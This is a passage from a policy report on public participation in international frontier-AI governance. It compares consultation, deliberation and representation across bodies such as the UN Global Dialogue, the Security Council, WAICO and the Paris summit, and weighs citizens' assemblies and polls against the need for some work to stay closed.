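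But the EU's seat is valuable because an office in Brussels has its own technical staff and can demand information from companies under EU law. The African Union Commission has no comparable powers over AI developers. Without its own evaluators, it would have little to contribute between meetings. It could start by drawing on Kenya's experience and borrowing a few specialists from national governments or universities, and take on work that the present members cannot do well, such as testing models in Amharic, Hausa and Arabic.

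## How far the public takes part

Governments represent their countries in the small groups, but they may not know what their citizens think about frontier AI. In these groups and at the UN, governments often meet AI companies, academics and professional campaigners, but they have rarely asked ordinary citizens for their views. Citizens have no vote in any of the groups or at the UN.

### Four levels of involvement

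Governments can inform the public by publishing what they decide. They can consult people by asking for their views, while remaining free to ignore them. They can have a group of citizens deliberate, usually over several days, by hearing evidence, questioning experts and agreeing on recommendations. Or they can give the public the power to approve or block a decision, directly or through parliament.

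Consultation and deliberation produce different kinds of opinion. Few people have a settled view on how much access to an AI model an outside tester needs, so a questionnaire would mostly record first reactions.

| Body | Highest level so far | Who gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Consultation | Anyone online, before the 2025 Paris summit |
| The Network | Information | Readers of its test reports and guidance |
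| G7 Hiroshima process | Consultation | Companies, academics and civil society groups that commented on the reporting form |
| Call for Control | Information | Readers of the text |
| Paris Declaration | Information | Readers of the text; a few non-profits appeared as signatories on the first list |
| WAICO | Information | Readers of the agreement |
| Pax Silica | Information | Readers of its declarations |
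| US–China channel | Information, barely | Readers of two short statements |
| Scientific Panel | Information | Readers of its reports |
| Global Dialogue | Consultation | Organisations and individuals that sent written submissions |
| Security Council | Information | Anyone who follows its public meetings |

The UN bodies are the easiest to follow. The UN streamed the Global Dialogue online and publishes machine-generated transcripts of many meetings. The smaller groups mostly publish finished texts, so an outsider can't see which proposals the governments dropped.

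WAICO's agreement has no provision for non-profits or companies as observers, although they may give it money. WAICO is the only one of the small groups with a founding treaty, which gives parliaments a chance to refuse. Governments can usually sign a non-binding declaration without asking parliament. But the first two approvals of WAICO's treaty came from China and Russia, where voters had little power to stop them.

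More than 2,600 candidates answered the open call for the Scientific Panel's 40 places, which are for experts. For everyone else, Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, suggests reading the Panel's reports, responding to them publicly and citing them in campaigns, none of which requires a formal role in the Panel's work.

### Who gets to speak to governments

Companies have been better represented than civil society at the most prominent meetings. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists four speakers for 23 September. Three are from AI companies, and the fourth, Bengio, co-chairs the UN's Panel.

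A year earlier, the briefers were Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. For the December 2024 meeting, the UN had announced that Guterres and "one or more civil society representatives" would speak. The representatives were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, so the "civil society" label doesn't guarantee that a speaker is independent of large AI developers.

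France had good reason to choose OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, because they knew more than almost anyone about that summer's intrusions and the Council needed to hear from them. But France could have added a consumer group or a trade union without losing any of that knowledge. Reuters reported that Altman himself told the Council that the most important decisions should go through democratic processes and accountable governments.

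The host also chose the guests for the Paris meeting in November. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry. The first list of signatories, from the Prime Minister of Canada, included four non-profits as well as companies and governments. The list released by the Government of the Netherlands the next morning had nine companies, nine governments and no non-profits.

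All four non-profits are specialists in AI safety or foreign policy. They can challenge a company on technical points, but none has a mass membership to answer to. The same is true of much of the campaigning in this field. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and the supporters include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers invite signatures only from those "of significant standing or achievement", so ordinary members of the public can't sign.

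Non-profits hold closed meetings too. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), 140 leaders and experts discussed red lines and AI incidents at the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, partly in two closed-door sessions. The speakers included a policy executive from Anthropic. People speak more freely in private, but such meetings are a poor substitute for consulting the public.

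### Access to the Global Dialogue

Civil society had much better access to the Dialogue in Geneva. More than 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE, though that figure includes companies and universities. Non-profits and companies had to obtain accreditation under the same rules. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that nobody could attend purely as an individual, so a citizen without an organisation had to watch online.

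The Co-Chairs' open invitation (UN, 2026) is dated 20 May, and registration closed on 25 June. That left five weeks, which is enough for an organisation with an office in Geneva but very short for a small group in Africa or Asia that has to raise the fare and get a visa.

The UN also let outsiders help run the discussions. Each thematic session was to have two senior representatives as chairs, one from a government and one from another group, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the session on safe and secure AI, runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies.

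The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) gives the views of five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum and a coalition that works on gender and technology. The coalitions welcomed the Dialogue but found few opportunities to talk directly with governments, and too few women and Indigenous people among the speakers. For the second session, they asked for a fair share of the speaking slots, help with visas, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. These complaints come from groups that were able to take part, so they may understate the difficulties of groups that weren't.

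The coalitions also wanted substantive changes, including a precautionary approach to developing AI and prohibitions on systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. These prohibitions are close to the narrow ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Council. He could present his proposal directly to the Council's members, while the coalitions sent theirs to the Co-Chairs, who might include them in a summary.

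### What the UN heard when it asked

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

People and organisations chose whether to write, so the submissions can't show what the world's population thinks. Still, Aneja and Gupta point out that more than half came from Asia and Africa, although the ITU's announcement did not include the ranking by region. Civil society sent the largest share. These figures make it harder to dismiss safety as a concern of rich countries alone.

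The respondents' effect on the outcome is difficult to trace. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but the General Assembly had already decided that the Dialogue would meet every year. Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting straight after the Dialogue likewise asked for more openness about how the agenda takes shape. The second session's Co-Chairs could meet much of this demand by publishing a short list of the main requests, with a reason for accepting or rejecting each.

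### The consultation before the Paris summit

The largest attempt to involve citizens in the work of a small group came before the Paris summit of February 2025. A coalition that included Sciences Po, the French Digital Council and the online consultation company Make.org asked people one question: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" According to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024), 11,661 people took part. Supporters included the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent.

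According to the results page *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, participants made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes on them, about ten votes per participant. They could agree or disagree with a proposal and mark it as realistic, obvious or nonsense. An algorithm used these reactions to identify the most popular ideas, which the organisers grouped into six themes. Anyone could join, so the participants were probably much more interested in AI than most people. They did not have to hear evidence or discuss a proposal with someone who disagreed.

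A separate consultation gathered the views of more than 200 experts. *Consultations ahead of the AI summit* reports, as its main finding, that citizens, academics and civil society agreed that regulation should be stronger. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* says that no earlier AI summit had involved outsiders so extensively in its preparation. This is credible, given how the earlier summits chose their guests, but the claim comes from the consultation's own organisers.

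The results were meant for the summit's working groups. The leaders' final statement, available from the Prime Minister of Canada, promises to "advance the public interest", which resembles the consultation's theme. But that theme was already in the question, so the resemblance doesn't show that the answers influenced the statement. Participants had definite views on regulation, but the governments adopted a non-binding statement with no new rules. No government has publicly traced a decision at the summit to the consultation.

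### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers usually choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, with quotas so that the group resembles the wider population. This corrects the main weakness of an open consultation, because people who would never volunteer an opinion on AI have a chance of being selected.

Organisers have already held citizens' assemblies on a global scale, though not on AI. The first Global Assembly, in 2021, brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss the climate crisis. A newer assembly on climate and food security had just finished its cross-border sessions in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). These projects show that people without a common language can deliberate together, given interpreters and enough time.

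In October 2023, Meta ran the best-known deliberation on AI across several countries, with Stanford University. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most participants in each country were willing to let a chatbot draw on past conversations or seem human, provided users knew. Meta chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers. The participants did not discuss whether anyone should build more dangerous models, or who should be able to stop a company that does.

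A Swiss assembly came closer to that question, but in only one region. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a November 2025 project that combined deliberation with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The assembly made 20 proposals, some for dedicated legislation. Its central message, according to the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, was that AI systems should not make decisions on their own in ways that weaken people's choices or make them dependent. The organisers hope to extend the project to the rest of Switzerland and intend the report to inform political debate, but this does not oblige any government to respond.

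Campaigners now want to connect such assemblies to international meetings. On 7 July 2026, while governments met at the Dialogue, 12 organisations launched a Citizens' Track elsewhere in Geneva. Connected by Data (2026), a British non-profit, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly among the organisers, but no governments.

In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies and three colleagues ask the leaders of international AI bodies to create "docking points", fixed places in a process where officials must hear and consider the conclusions of citizens' assemblies. They also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and for connecting them. Their plan would address the main failure in Paris, where citizens' views reached the organisers but nobody had to respond to them.

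Davies and colleagues overstate the case when they write that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". There is good evidence that ordinary people can discuss highly technical subjects sensibly, but much less evidence that governments follow their recommendations. An assembly might strengthen a government that already wants stricter rules, but it seems unlikely to persuade the American government to accept international oversight.

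### What opinion polls add

Polls reach far more people than assemblies. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran an online survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters expected international laws to play a part. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, so demand for such laws could well be higher now.

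This is strong evidence that international rules interest people other than diplomats. But "international laws" can mean anything from labels on AI-generated images to inspectors in laboratories, and a person can support the first and oppose the second. The answers don't show whether people would prefer the UN, the G7 or WAICO to write the rules, or whether they would still want rules that delayed useful products. An online survey also misses people without internet access, who number 2.2 billion according to the ITU. A more useful poll would describe two or three actual proposals, such as mandatory testing before release, and include the drawbacks of each.

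### Whether the work has to be closed

Governments have good reasons to keep the public out of some of this work. Publishing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or an unpatched flaw in a company's network, would help people who want to exploit them. Some of the work also requires technical expertise. When three institutes got different scores for the same model, they had to compare code and transcripts to find out why, and a citizens' assembly could not have helped. An assembly also takes months to organise, which is too slow for incidents that need a response within hours.

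Neither reason applies to the choice of how much risk to accept. Suppose testers find that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a toxin and also halves the time needed to develop certain drugs. Experts can measure both effects and argue about the uncertainty. But the Network's members can't settle by measurement alone whether the drugs are worth the danger, or whether people who will never be able to afford them should share the risk.

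Companies now make much of that choice themselves. OpenAI's policy, for example, defines the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Its staff know the model better than anyone else, but they have a commercial interest in releasing it, and the public did not elect them.

Technical and political questions partly overlap. Testers make value judgements when they decide which harms to look for or what counts as an acceptable answer, and citizens can't sensibly choose a limit if no test can detect when it is crossed. The two groups therefore have to work in sequence. Experts explain what they can measure and how reliably, citizens or their representatives decide what is intolerable, and experts then design the tests. This doesn't require publishing dangerous details, because a person can decide how much help with a weapon is too much without seeing the prompt that produces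 it.

The argument for secrecy is convincing for test data and live incidents but weak for risk limits, membership rules and the reasons behind a decision. The public has the strongest claim to take part in those last three subjects, but that doesn't make a global vote a good way to decide them. In an assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, about 35 would come from India and China and only four from the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The US government would not accept a veto from such a body. A binding vote is more realistic in national parliaments, which an international assembly could advise.

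Switzerland is well placed to try this because it hosts the next AI summit in June 2027 and has recent experience with an assembly on the subject. The organisers would have to start recruiting within weeks. Before the first session, they would also need governments to promise a written reply, or the participants could end up like the 11,661 people who answered the question in Paris.
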